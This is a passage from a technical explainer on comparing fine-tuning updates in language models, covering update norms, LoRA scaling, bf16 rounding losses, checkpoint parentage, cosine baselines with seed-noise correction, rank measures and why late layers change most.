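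Two regimes trained on the same amount of text can take different numbers of steps. Altaf matched the number of training tokens across data types, but Python files are long and fill up the 512-token training sequences, so the code run took 680 steps and the SFT run 1,840. The code run's update was about 40% smaller than the SFT run's. Matching the number of steps instead required about 2.5 times as many code tokens. Batch size also affects the number of steps, since doubling it halves the steps needed to get through the same data.

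### Why small base weights give large relative norms

Adam's step does not depend on how large a weight already is, so if the weights in two matrices move by similar amounts, the matrix with smaller base weights will have the larger relative norm. In the Qwen SFT run, the RMS change was about 0.00055. That change would give a relative norm of 0.55% in a matrix whose weights are typically 0.1 in magnitude, and 2.75% in one whose weights are typically 0.02. A layer profile could therefore show the second matrix changing five times as much, even though Adam moved the weights in both by the same amount.

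A higher relative norm could matter, because the same absolute change may affect a matrix of small weights more. But it isn't evidence that training changed that matrix more than others. Plotting the RMS change next to the relative norm helps, because if only the relative norm peaks at a layer, the peak comes from the base model's smaller weights there.

### What LoRA changes

Developers choose which matrices receive a LoRA adapter, and all other weights stay unchanged. Many configurations adapt only some of the attention matrices. The MLP weights in such a run would stay the same whatever the task, so their lack of change isn't evidence about the task. Full fine-tuning can also leave some weights frozen, like the embeddings in Altaf's runs.

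Within the adapted matrices, the size of the update s·BA depends on the rank and the scaling factor, because Adam moves the entries of B and A and not those of W. B starts at zero, and A starts with small random values, typically about 1/√(3d) in size, where d is the number of columns in W. Over a short run at a low learning rate A hardly changes. If a typical entry of B has moved by a distance b, a typical weight in W has then moved by about

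s · √r · b / √(3d)

Suppose that Adam moves a typical entry of LoRA's B matrix by b, and that A stays close to its usual random initialization. For a weight matrix W with 5,120 columns and a scaling factor of 2, a typical weight then changes by about 0.26b at rank 256 and 0.05b at rank 8. Full fine-tuning applies Adam to W directly, so with the same data, learning rate and number of steps, a typical weight might move by about b. LoRA should therefore produce a smaller update.

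The scaling factor s is usually a constant α divided by the rank r. With α fixed, raising the rank from 8 to 256 makes the update about 5.7 times smaller by this estimate. If α rises in proportion to the rank, s stays the same and the update becomes about 5.7 times larger.

*NormTune* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with LoRA and two other adapter designs, Bone and MoRA, all at rank 256 and with the same learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The training data was S1K-1.1, a small set of problems with long worked reasoning. All three adapters moved the weights much less than full fine-tuning, as measured by the entry-by-entry L1 norm of each layer's merged updates, and the gap was largest in the early layers.

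The estimate above predicts the overall gap, but it doesn't explain why the gap is larger in the early layers. Li and colleagues also ran the adapters at rank 8 on three kinds of task. The early-layer gap appeared on reasoning problems but was not marked on commonsense questions or summaries of long government reports. The summary runs used the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data as the reasoning runs, so the training data probably do explain the early-layer gap.

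Li and colleagues trace it to a conflict between tokens. Words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which mark turns in the reasoning, produced gradients in the early layers that opposed those from the rest of the text, making the total gradient smaller. Smaller gradients cannot fully explain it, because the runs used Adam, which compensates for uniformly small gradients. The conflict would also have to make the gradients less consistent from step to step.

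Raising the learning rate for layers that had moved little in the first 30 steps increased rank-256 LoRA's average score on four reasoning benchmarks from 55.2% to 68.6%, compared with 66.4% for full fine-tuning. Raising it tenfold in every layer lowered LoRA's score to 49.7% and full fine-tuning's to 4.9%. LoRA's greater tolerance fits the estimate that it moves the weights less at any given learning rate. The scores come from a single training seed, and two of the benchmarks are mathematics contests with at most 30 problems, so small differences between the methods don't mean much.

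Training fewer weights does not always give a smaller update. Liu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT the Veil for the Truth*, describe a method that trains only 5% of the weights at a time, choosing those that are largest in a low-rank approximation of the weight matrix. They report a substantially larger update than with either LoRA or full fine-tuning. So if a fully fine-tuned model loses an ability that a LoRA-trained model keeps, the update norms alone are not enough to explain the loss.

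### Updates that rounding erases

The usual 16-bit format for released weights, bf16, keeps only 8 significant binary digits. The gap between neighbouring values is 0.4% to 0.8% of the weight's size, and a change smaller than half the gap rounds back to the old value. For a weight of 0.05, the gap is about 0.00024, so an Adam step of 0.00002, a twelfth of the gap, would be rounded away on its own.

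If the training software keeps the weights in bf16, rounding erases each such step before the next one, so even 1,000 steps in the same direction leave the weight unchanged. At this learning rate, only weights smaller than about 0.008 would normally move. In Altaf's first runs, which kept the weights in bf16, 77–98% of the weights never changed. Altaf discarded these runs and trained again with the weights in fp32, using bf16 only for intermediate computations. In the new runs, at most one weight in 100,000 was unchanged.

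An update from the first kind of run would look sparse and concentrated among small weights. Someone who did not know about the rounding might mistake this pattern for a general effect of fine-tuning.

Saving the model in bf16 after training in fp32 does less damage, because the small steps can add up before the rounding. It still erases weights' total changes if they are too small. Altaf measured the effect in OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose developers at the Allen Institute for AI published a checkpoint after each stage of post-training:

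| Stage | Relative update norm | Entries that are exactly zero | Directions above the rounding floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base to SFT | 9.8% | 0.0% | not computed |
| SFT to DPO | 0.4% | 38.8% | 13% |
| DPO to RL | 0.3% | 51.6% | 3% |

The rounding floor is an estimate of the strongest direction that rounding alone could create in an update. Altaf simulated the rounding errors of both checkpoints, subtracted one set from the other and found the largest singular value of the resulting matrix. Only 13% of the update's singular values in the DPO stage and 3% in the RL stage were larger, so most of the weaker directions could be rounding error. The simulation treats the two checkpoints' errors as independent, which overstates the error when a weight barely moves.

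Nearly all of the change in OLMo's weights came from SFT. The DPO and RL updates each measured 0.3–0.4% of the norm of the weights. By a rough calculation, independent rounding errors in two bf16 checkpoints add up to about 0.2%, so the layer profiles of these two updates would be hard to interpret. Their small size also doesn't show that DPO and RL taught the model little, and Altaf draws no conclusion about preference training from them.

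Larger updates had a much smaller share of entries that were exactly zero. Most of the released instruction-tuned models in the study had relative norms between 6% and 13%, and only 1.5–3.1% of their update entries were zero. The exception was Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had a relative norm of 1.2% and 14% zeros.

### A checkpoint with the wrong parent

The SFT row in the table depends on finding the right base model, which was difficult. Altaf found that the weights of the obvious choice, the main version of the released OLMo 2 1B base model, had a cosine of 0.00 with those of the SFT checkpoint across all 112 matrices. The two models did not start from the same random weights.

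The real parent was the final checkpoint of a later training run, which the developers had published only as a side branch of the model's repository. Its cosine similarity to the SFT model was 0.995. Two earlier runs, which the model's page describes as exploratory, reached 0.991. Altaf has not confirmed with the developers why the main version differs.

Subtracting the wrong base model still gave an update with a stable rank close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. Stable rank, a common summary of an update's shape, is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of the largest singular value, and it is low when a few directions dominate. As a fraction of its largest possible value, it was 0.077 for the difference between the unrelated models, 0.080 for the real SFT update and 0.336 for a random matrix.

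The relative norm would have given some warning, because two unrelated sets of weights with equal norms differ by about 141% of that norm. But a relative norm that large can also occur between related models. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a specialist model that descends from its base, has a relative norm of 156% after a very large amount of further training. The cosine similarity between the full sets of weights is a better check. It was at least 0.99 for all seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models in the study and between 0.20 and 0.60 for the specialists.

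### The update in training and the update in the released model

A LoRA adapter trained in fp32 can lose most of its effect when developers merge it into a bf16 base model. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, from Abacus.AI, measured this loss in its own fine-tune of Nemotron-3.5, a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA model. The typical change to a weight was 1.5% of the gap to the next bf16 value, and only 2.6% of the weights changed enough to round to a new value. The stored update kept 34% of the trained update's norm.

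Rounding also changed the update's direction, because a change survives only if it is large enough relative to the gap between representable values near its weight. The cosine between the stored and trained updates was 0.26. The gap is wider for larger weights, so a change that survives in a small weight can vanish in a large one, regardless of how important either weight is to the task.

NVIDIA also offers a compressed version of the model, which stores some weights in 8 bits and others in 4. When the researchers merged the same adapter into that version, only 7% of the update's norm survived, and the 4-bit weights did not change. They then trained a separate fine-tune for the compressed version, with a higher learning rate for the 8-bit weights. They froze the 4-bit matrices and instead adapted 80 matrices that NVIDIA stores in bf16. This fine-tune's stored update had a cosine similarity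 of 0.12 with its trained update. The two released fine-tunes were trained on the same data in the same order, but each changed 80 matrices that the other did not, purely because of the storage formats.

The surviving share also grows during training. In the bf16 run it was 7% after 5 steps, 34% after 100 and 38% after 158, as more weights accumulated enough change to reach a new value. So if we measured only the saved checkpoints, the update would seem to grow faster than it did in training.

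To avoid losing the benefit of fine-tuning, the researchers rounded the merged weights at every training step, so that the loss depended on the weights they would release. They compared the result with an ordinary LoRA run that used the same data, learning rate and loss, but whose merged weights they rounded only at the end. Both sets of released weights were equally far from the base. In both, the stored update had about 34% of the trained update's norm and a cosine of 0.26 with it.

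The two fine-tuned models' benchmark scores differed. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, the model trained with rounding solved 69.1% of the tasks and the ordinary LoRA model 63.5%. The base model scored 60.7% according to NVIDIA and 63.3% in the researchers' own tests, so by the researchers' measurement the ordinary LoRA model had gained almost nothing. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, the model trained with rounding scored 72.3%, the base model 71.1% and the ordinary LoRA model 70.5%.

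These scores are all for the bf16 model. The compressed fine-tune gained 1.2 points on Terminal-Bench over NVIDIA's figure for its base, compared with 8.4 for the bf16 fine-tune. The researchers attribute the difference to the 4-bit matrices that could not change, since the corresponding matrices accounted for 43% of the stored change in the bf16 version.

The comparison with ordinary LoRA does not isolate the effect of rounding, because the other run also imitated some numerical details of the software that serves the model. The ordinary adapter has no score from before the merge, so it is unclear how much it had improved the model by then. The company was also testing its own method, with one training run of each kind. Still, the two models show that updates can match in size and survive rounding equally well yet lead to different behaviour.

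### What to check before comparing norms

For two regimes A and B, these checks cover most of the problems above. The first three need only the checkpoints.

1. Compute the cosine between the whole weights of each fine-tuned model and the base. For ordinary post-training, a value below about 0.99 is a reason to look for another parent, including on the side branches of the model's repository.
2. Count the entries of each update that are exactly zero, matrix by matrix. A matrix in which every entry is zero was probably frozen. A large share of zeros spread over many matrices points to rounding, especially if the larger weights are the ones that did not move.
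3. Note the number format of all three checkpoints. If any is in bf16 and the relative norm is below about half a percent, estimate the rounding floor before interpreting the layer profile.
4. List the matrices each regime could train, with the rank and scaling of any adapter, and compare the norms only over the matrices that both regimes could change.
5. Find out the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and the number of steps. Divide each measured norm by the norm that wandering alone would produce. If A and B are twice as far apart in size as their schedules predict, there is something left to explain.
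6. Subtract the base from the weights that the capability tests actually ran on. An adapter file and a merged, rounded model can contain very different updates.

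## How similar must two updates be before the similarity means anything?

The two reinforcement learning updates in the chess study had a cosine of 0.034. Two random updates with that many weights would have a cosine of around 0.00001, so the runs clearly had something in common. But two runs of the same regime with different seeds (the numbers that fix random choices such as the order of the training examples) might have had a cosine of 0.05 or 0.5. Without knowing the cosine for such a pair, we can't tell whether 0.034 is high or low.

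### Random updates are too easy to beat

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero and is typically about 1/√d in size. The squares of a unit vector's d entries add up to 1, so they average 1/d, and a typical entry is about 1/√d in size. A random vector is equally likely to point in any direction, so its cosine with any fixed direction is about as large as one of its entries. The typical cosine is about 3 × 10⁻⁵ for a billion weights and 10⁻⁵ for ten billion. Small tensors have larger random cosines (about 0.03 for a normalisation vector with 896 entries), so the baseline varies within a layer profile.

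Almost anything that two training runs share will lift their cosine above this level. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compares GRPO with evolution strategies, a method that adds random noise to all the weights, scores the noisy copies and moves towards the better ones. Both reached similar task performance on Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B. The cosines between their updates ranged from 0.00008 to 0.00027, which is 4.5 to 17 times the typical random value. That similarity would be statistically significant, but for practical purposes the updates are at right angles. The evolution strategies runs moved the weights almost exactly as far as a random walk would, so anything they shared with GRPO was a tiny part of their updates.

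Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, compared updates from released models that had a common base. They wrote each update in terms of the base matrix's singular directions, where diagonal entries change the strength of existing directions and off-diagonal entries mix them. In seven of the eight pairs, the off-diagonal parts had cosines between 0.003 and 0.146, all above the random baseline. They infer a weak but real tendency that comes from the base model and the type of task.

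Qi and colleagues used only random matrices as the baseline, so it is unclear whether a cosine of 0.146 between two different regimes is low or about what two runs of the same regime would give. They also compared SFT updates with the updates from later RL on the same model. Those cosines never exceeded about 0.008 in magnitude, yet 9 of the 12 differed significantly from chance, and six of the nine were negative. Qi and colleagues interpret the negative ones as RL partly reversing SFT. But at a cosine of −0.008, the part of the RL update that opposes the SFT update accounts for less than 0.01% of the RL update's squared norm.

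### Agreement from weight decay alone

AdamW multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay setting. With η = 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1, the factor is 0.99999. After 1,000 steps at a constant learning rate, decay shrinks the base weights by about 1%, whatever the training data.

Suppose two regimes both use these settings. Each update then contains the same term, −0.01·W. Suppose also that the rest of each update has a norm of 2% of the base norm and is unrelated to W and to the other regime's update. Then

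D = 0.01² · ‖W‖² = 0.0001 · ‖W‖²

E_A = E_B = (0.01² + 0.02²) · ‖W‖² = 0.0005 · ‖W‖²

cos(ΔW_A, ΔW_B) = 0.0001 / 0.0005 = 0.2

This similarity is thousands of times the random baseline, though the two regimes learned nothing in common. If the learning rate fell to zero along a cosine curve, the shrinkage would be about half as large and the cosine similarity would be about 0.06.

One more sum per matrix, the dot product of W and ΔW, is enough to detect this. In the example, each update has a cosine of −0.45 with the base weights. An analyst can remove the component along W from both updates,

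ΔW − (⟨W, ΔW⟩ / ‖W‖²) · W

and compute the cosine of what remains, which here is zero. This also removes any real rescaling that training produced, so it makes sense to report both cosines.

Weight decay can't explain the cosines that Qi and colleagues found, because uniformly shrinking W changes only the diagonal entries in their coordinates, and they compared the off-diagonal ones. LoRA runs also avoid this shrinkage, because W is frozen and any decay acts on A and B.

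### Correcting for run-to-run noise

Comparing two regimes properly takes at least one more run of each with a new seed. Each run's update can then be split into a part S that every run of the regime would share and noise N that differs from run to run:

Δ_A = S_A + N_A  Δ_A′ = S_A + N_A′  Δ_B = S_B + N_B

Here Δ_A′ is the second run of regime A. Assume the noise terms are independent of each other and of the shared parts. With so many dimensions they are then almost at right angles, and their dot products nearly vanish:

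Δ_A · Δ_A′ ≈ ‖S_A‖²  Δ_A · Δ_B ≈ S_A · S_B

Two runs of regime A have about the same norm. Their cosine, cos_AA, is therefore about ‖S_A‖²/‖Δ_A‖², which is the fraction of the update's energy that repeats from run to run. The same holds for cos_BB. Substituting these into the cosine between the regimes gives

cos(S_A, S_B) ≈ cos_AB / √(cos_AA · cos_BB)

Psychologists have long used this formula, the correction for attenuation, to estimate how strongly two traits are related when the tests for both are unreliable.

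If cos_AB is 0.25, cos_AA is 0.50 and cos_BB is 0.30, the denominator is √0.15, or about 0.39. This is the highest cosine the two regimes could reach even if their repeatable parts pointed in the same direction. The corrected cosine is 0.25/0.39, or about 0.65, so the repeatable parts are fairly similar even though the raw cosine looks low. The corrected value is sensitive to the seed cosines, and would be 0.79 if cos_BB were 0.20. Several seeds per regime would make it more reliable.

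The correction can also be badly wrong. In the weight decay example, suppose the 2% of other movement is pure noise, so it differs between seeds too. Then cos_AA, cos_BB and cos_AB are all 0.2, and the corrected cosine is 1, because the repeatable part of both updates is the shrinkage, which is identical in the two regimes.

A content-free control uses the same training procedure as the real run, but removes the signal of interest from the data, for instance by scrambling the words of each document. If regime A's update is as similar to the control's as to regime B's, the similarity between A and B probably comes from the training procedure. The cosine between an update and a direction already tied to a known behaviour needs the same kind of control.

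What counts as noise depends on what changes between the two runs. If only the order of the examples changes, the repeatable part of the update includes anything specific to those examples. If each run uses a new sample of data, effects specific to the examples count as noise. The runs of A should also use different seeds from the runs of B, because otherwise their updates may share noise.

### Published cosines between SFT, DPO and RL

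Shared noise was a large factor in Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues' *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026). They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct with six losses on maths solutions written by a larger model, using rank-32 LoRA adapters on the attention matrices. All the main runs used the same seed.

Three losses gave almost the same update, with cosines of about 0.97: ordinary SFT on all the solutions, SFT on only the correct ones, and a loss that weighted each solution by whether it was correct. Multiplying each token's loss by the probability the model gave that token produced an update with a cosine of 0.57 with SFT, and DPO's update had a cosine of only 0.06 with SFT.

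Nikolich and colleagues then repeated SFT with a second seed. The two SFT updates had a cosine of only 0.07 at the lowest learning rate they tried and 0.36 at the highest, and the main SFT run used a learning rate between these. Putting 0.97 and 0.36 into the noise correction gives 2.7, but a cosine cannot exceed 1, so the assumption of independent noise must be wrong.

The cause is the random starting value of LoRA's A matrix, which hardly changes in a short run at a low learning rate. Two runs with the same seed start from the same A, so their updates respond to nearly the same input directions. Across the two seeds, the strongest output direction of the updates agreed almost perfectly (0.99), while the strongest input direction barely agreed (0.07). The two models still behaved alike, and when Nikolich and colleagues averaged the two updates, the loss hardly increased. They conclude that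 the 0.97 came partly from the shared starting values.

The low cosines are more informative, because DPO used the same seed as SFT. But its learning rate was ten times smaller, and it trained on about 1,800 pairs, compared with 75,000 examples for most of the others. Changing the learning rate tenfold reduced the cosine between two SFT updates to about 0.55, so the 0.06 cosine can't be attributed to the DPO loss alone.

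They also ran GRPO in its usual on-policy form. Its update had a cosine similarity of 0.025 with the SFT update and was about a tenth of the size at the same learning rate. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, was 94.0% for the starting model, 93.7% after GRPO and 87.6% after SFT. SFT's loss of accuracy could be related to the difference in direction or the difference in size, and the cosine can't distinguish between these explanations.

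| Study | Updates compared | Cosine | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | SFT and RL | 0.009–0.146, and 0.982 for one pair | Random matrices |
| Qi and colleagues | RL and RL | 0.003–0.037 | Random matrices |
| Qi and colleagues | SFT and SFT, different recipes | 0.022 | Random matrices |
| Nikolich and colleagues | SFT and DPO | 0.06 | Two SFT seeds, 0.07–0.36 |
| Nikolich and colleagues | SFT and GRPO | 0.025 | Two SFT seeds, 0.07–0.36 |
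| *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* | Evolution strategies and GRPO | 0.0001–0.0003 | Theoretical estimate |

Of these studies, only Nikolich and colleagues report a seed baseline, and only for SFT. Their GRPO result comes from a single seed.

The cosine similarity of 0.982 is between the updates of two versions of Qwen3-14B, one trained with SFT and the other with GRPO. The updates were also nearly equal in size, at 8.4% and 8.3% of the base norm. Qi and colleagues conclude that the choice of algorithm has almost no effect on the update's direction when the data and computing budget match.

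Subtracting the wrong starting checkpoint could produce the same numbers. Four other models in the study were trained on maths by RL directly from a base model, and their weights moved by only 0.1–0.5%. The other large RL update, 8.1%, is from a web research agent built on Qwen3-8B, and it is close to the 8.4% that Altaf measured between the pretrained and finished versions of that model. If training started from one version and Qi and colleagues subtracted the other, both 14B updates would include Qwen's own post-training, which would make them look nearly identical. By the law of cosines, the two fine-tuned 14B models are only about 1.6% apart, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Comparing both models with Qwen's pretrained and finished 14B checkpoints would settle the question.

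Comparing checkpoints from one run is not a substitute for training again with a second seed. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) found that the update early in a run already points in nearly the same direction as the final one. Some of that agreement must come from shared noise, because the later update contains the earlier one.

### Controlled fine-tunes with scrambled and swapped data

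Altaf's small fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M include content-free controls, such as a run on shuffled words and DPO with half the labels swapped. Altaf also repeated the SFT, Wikipedia, code and DPO runs with a new seed and a new sample of data. None of the runs used weight decay, so weight decay can't explain any similarity between their updates.

The comparison uses the overlap between the strongest output directions. For each matrix, Altaf took the 16 strongest output directions of two updates, as the columns of U_A and U_B, and computed

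overlap = ‖U_Aᵀ U_B‖² / 16

The overlap is 1 if both sets span the same 16-dimensional space. For random sets it averages 0.02–0.04.

| Updates compared | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, two seeds | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Wikipedia, two seeds | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Code, two seeds | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| SFT and Wikipedia | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| SFT and code | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Wikipedia and code | 0.20 | 0.12 |
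| Wikipedia and shuffled words | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| SFT and shuffled words | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| DPO, two seeds | 0.28 | – |
| DPO and half-swapped DPO | 0.27 | – |
| Random directions | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Unlike a cosine, the overlap ignores the input directions, the strength of each direction and the sign, so an update and its exact opposite have an overlap of 1 and a cosine of −1. Nikolich and colleagues found that two LoRA runs with different seeds can have almost the same output directions and a cosine near zero. The overlap also leaves out everything beyond the top 16 directions, which is a lot in these updates. Overlaps therefore can't be used in the noise correction.

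Overlaps between updates can be compared with each other as well as with the overlap expected by chance. On Qwen, the SFT and code updates overlap five times as much as random directions would. However, an SFT update overlaps by 0.17 with an update from training on scrambled text, which is about half the 0.32 overlap between two SFT runs. The data matters more on SmolLM2, where runs on different data overlap about a quarter to a third as much as two runs of the same regime with different seeds.

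The DPO runs started from the Qwen SFT model and used 10,000 pairs of responses. On new pairs, the half-swapped control scored 51%, which is about chance, while the real run scored 65% and its second seed 74%. Yet the real run's update overlapped about as much with the control's (0.27) as with the second seed's (0.28).

Altaf concludes that almost none of the update's shape or direction comes from having learned the preferences. But the comparison is slightly uneven, because the control used the same pairs as the real run, with half of them swapped, while the second seed used a different sample. The control's overlap with the real run could therefore come from shared examples and the second seed's from shared preferences, with the two effects similar in size by chance. A control with a new sample of half-swapped pairs would test this. The experiment also covers only one small model, which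 learned the preferences weakly.

### Why rank measures disagree about the same update

Another way to summarise an update is by its rank, the number of independent directions it uses. Under this strict definition, trained updates nearly always have full rank, because even a tiny component counts. Researchers therefore use measures that give tiny components less weight, but these can produce very different values for the same matrix.

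A matrix with 100 singular values, one equal to 10 and 99 equal to 1, has 100 of its 199 units of energy in the strong direction. The table shows five measures for this matrix and for Altaf's SFT update of Qwen. For the update, each measure is given as a percentage of its largest possible value, next to the same measure for a random matrix.

| Measure | Definition | Example, out of 100 | SFT update | Random matrix |
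|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | Singular values at least 1% as large as the top one | 100 | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| Effective rank | Exponential of the entropy of the singular values, scaled to add up to 1 | 88 | 81.6% | 92.8% |
| 90% energy rank | Fewest directions that hold 90% of the energy | 81 | 54.1% | 71.6% |
| Participation ratio | 1 divided by the sum of the squared energy shares | 3.9 | 38.1% | 75.4% |
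| Stable rank | 1 divided by the top direction's energy share | 2.0 | 9.7% | 43.6% |

The threshold count gives a direction with 1% of the top strength the same weight as the top one, while stable rank depends entirely on the top direction's share. Three of the measures belong to a single family. If p_i is the share of energy in direction i, the family is

R_α = ( Σ p_i^α )^(1/(1−α))

The order α determines how much the strongest directions count. Order 0 counts every nonzero direction, like the threshold count without a threshold. Order 2 is the participation ratio, and as α goes to infinity, R_α approaches stable rank. R_α never rises as α increases, so a stable rank lower than a count is not evidence about fine-tuning. The effect of fine-tuning shows in the gap between the update and the random matrix, which is 2% for the threshold count and 78% for stable rank because the update has a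 few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones.

An update can have 97% of full rank without being spread evenly over all directions, though Altaf at first concluded that it was. The rank also depends on an arbitrary threshold for which singular values to count. Counting only those above 10% of the largest gives 79% for the update and 96% for the random matrix. Qi and colleagues found that the numerical rank of one weight matrix appeared to rise by 1,439 after training, because about 1,400 tiny singular values had crossed the limit set by floating-point precision. With a threshold of 0.001, no matrix's rank changed by more than 87.

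Stable rank separates the updates from noise much more clearly, but it is a poor guide to what the model learned:

| Matrix | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| SFT update | 0.097 | 0.025 |
| Wikipedia update | 0.093 | 0.020 |
| Code update | 0.094 | 0.034 |
| Shuffled-words update | 0.042 | 0.009 |
| DPO update | 0.053 | – |
| Half-swapped DPO update | 0.055 | – |
| Pretrained weights | 0.178 | 0.140 |
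| Random matrix | 0.436 | 0.354 |

On Qwen, updates from instruction data (SFT), Wikipedia and code had almost the same stable rank. On SmolLM2, the differences between them were far larger than the difference between two seeds, which was at most 0.0003. The data therefore did affect the shape of the update, but SFT fell between Wikipedia and code. Scrambled text produced the most concentrated updates. Training on code for as many steps as SFT raised the code update's stable rank to 0.114 on Qwen and 0.042 on SmolLM2, so the amount of training matters too.

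The shape of the matrix also affects the baseline. For a random matrix with m rows and n columns, stable rank is about mn/(√m + √n)², which is a quarter of the maximum for a square matrix and about half for Qwen's long, thin k and v matrices. Relative to the maximum, an update to only q and o will therefore seem more concentrated than an update to only k and v, even if both are pure noise.

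## Why do the last layers often change most, and does that make them the important ones?

Fine-tuning updates are often larger towards the output. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained 1,070 SFT models from twelve base models of roughly 7 billion parameters and found this pattern, which they report in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape ...*. In the Nemotron fine-tune from *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, the last third of the model held more than half of the stored update's energy. Adapters can make the difference between early and late layers larger. In *NormTune*, Li and colleagues found that adapter updates on reasoning data undershoot those of full fine-tuning most in the early layers.

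An analyst who sees this profile in a model that has lost an ability may well look for the damage in the last few layers. Whether that is sensible depends on why those layers changed most.

### Why late layers might move further

Training compares the model's output with the desired text and sends a correction back through the layers. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, suggest that this signal weakens on its way back, so that the late layers receive the strongest corrections. Weakening isn't automatic in a transformer, though. Since the running sum is h_(l+1) = h_l + f_l(h_l), the gradient of the loss L passes back as

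∂L/∂h_l = (I + J_l)ᵀ · ∂L/∂h_(l+1)

where J_l is the derivative of the layer's contribution f_l and I is the identity matrix. The identity term passes the whole gradient on to the layer below. Adam also largely cancels differences in gradient size, so for late weights to move further, their gradients would normally have to be more consistent from step to step, and not just larger.

Late layers may also be more specific to the task. Zhao and colleagues used the logit lens, which feeds the running sum after each layer directly into the output head, to check whether it predicted the right next token. In OLMo 2 32B, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, stayed below 5% for the first 50 layers and passed 60% within the last 14. If the output forms only near the end, new kinds of output might mainly need changes there. But the output head was trained on vectors from the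 last layer, so it may not decode an answer that layer 40 already holds in another form.

Sometimes the training recipe makes the later layers change more. Layer-wise learning-rate decay gives each layer a slightly lower learning rate than the layer after it. At a factor of 0.95 per layer, the first layer of a 12-layer model gets 57% of the last layer's learning rate, and under Adam its weights would move roughly 57% as far.

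Differences in activations can also grow with depth because each layer's input contains the effects of all earlier changes. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) trained small, selected parts of LoRA adapters with GRPO on Qwen2.5 models. Most of the selected parameters were in the lower layers, yet the logit-lens predictions differed most from the base model's in the later layers.

### Forcing every layer to take equal steps

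In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) tried to separate the effect of step size from the other explanations. The study covers 240 runs on 15 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, including BERT, several GPT-style transformers, a state-space model and a recurrent network. All the training text came from Wikipedia, and no run used instruction tuning.

Billa measured changes in activations rather than weights, comparing each model's activations on 290 fixed inputs at seven depths before and after training. The change at each depth is the Procrustes distance, which is the difference that remains after scaling the two sets of activations to the same size and rotating one to match the other as closely as possible. It runs from 0 to √2. A line fitted through the seven distances has a positive slope if the change grows towards the output. The slope was positive in 189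 of the 190 runs without the control.

For the control, Billa rescaled each layer's change after every AdamW step:

ΔW_l ← ΔW_l · (0.001 · ‖W_l‖ / ‖ΔW_l‖)

Every layer therefore moved by 0.1% of its own norm at each step, in the direction AdamW chose. If larger steps in the late layers fully explained the slope, it should have disappeared.

The table gives the slope without the control and then with it. In a sequential block, as in Llama and OLMo 2, the MLP takes as input the running sum after attention has added to it, while in a parallel block attention and the MLP take the same vector. Language modelling means predicting the next token (or a masked one, for BERT), and span denoising means restoring masked stretches of text. SimCSE and Barlow Twins, which Billa calls contrastive, train the model to produce similar vectors from two slightly different passes over the same sentence.

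| Model | Block | Language modelling | Span denoising | SimCSE | Barlow Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Sequential | 0.27 → 0.24 | 0.23 → 0.24 | 0.55 → 0.67 | 0.64 → 0.67 |
| OPT-125M | Sequential | 0.21 → 0.30 | 0.19 → 0.39 | 0.33 → −0.23 | 0.30 → 0.35 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.51 → 0.61 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.85 → −0.01 | 0.65 → 0.38 |
| Pythia-160M | Parallel | 0.13 → 0.00 | 0.18 → 0.02 | 0.42 → −0.11 | 0.28 → −0.24 |
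| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.27 → 0.16 | 0.31 → 0.16 | 0.40 → −0.15 | 0.28 → −0.16 |
| OPT-1.3B | Sequential | 0.22 → 0.10 | – | – | – |
| Pythia-1.4B | Parallel | 0.17 → 0.27 | – | – | – |

The late-layer concentration remained in BERT on every objective, and in OPT-125M and GPT-2 medium on every objective except SimCSE. It disappeared almost completely in Pythia-160M. CodeGen kept a little over half of it on the two language-modelling objectives and lost it on the contrastive ones. On plain language modelling, it remained in both larger models and became steeper in Pythia-1.4B. Billa concludes that the profile has several causes, and that their mix depends on the architecture, objective and model size. The largest model tested with the control had 1.4 billion parameters, so the 6.9-billion figure applies only to the ordinary profile.

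Billa attributes the contrastive collapse to early layers whose gradients are almost zero. The control scales these gradients up into full-sized steps that are mostly noise. It also disturbed the models much more than ordinary training did. Billa chose the 0.1% step to give a similar overall change, but for language modelling in Pythia-160M the distance at 40% of the depth was 0.96 with the control and 0.09 without it. Since the distance can't exceed 1.41, a profile that is already high in the early layers has little room to rise in later ones.

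Layers that take equal-sized steps can also end up with different total changes. After the 15,625 steps of the larger runs, a layer whose steps pointed in unrelated directions would end up about 12.5% of its norm from where it started. If just 3% of each step's length lay along a common direction, the layer would end up almost 50% away. So if late layers still change more even with equal steps, the cause could be more consistent updates in those layers or the build-up of earlier changes in the activations. Neither would show that the late layers matter more to the task.

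### Layer-by-layer results for SFT

Zhao and colleagues studied OLMo 2 (1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters) and Mistral 7B. These models are closer to the usual case of regimes A and B. They chose these families because each includes a base model and a version trained with SFT but no later preference training.

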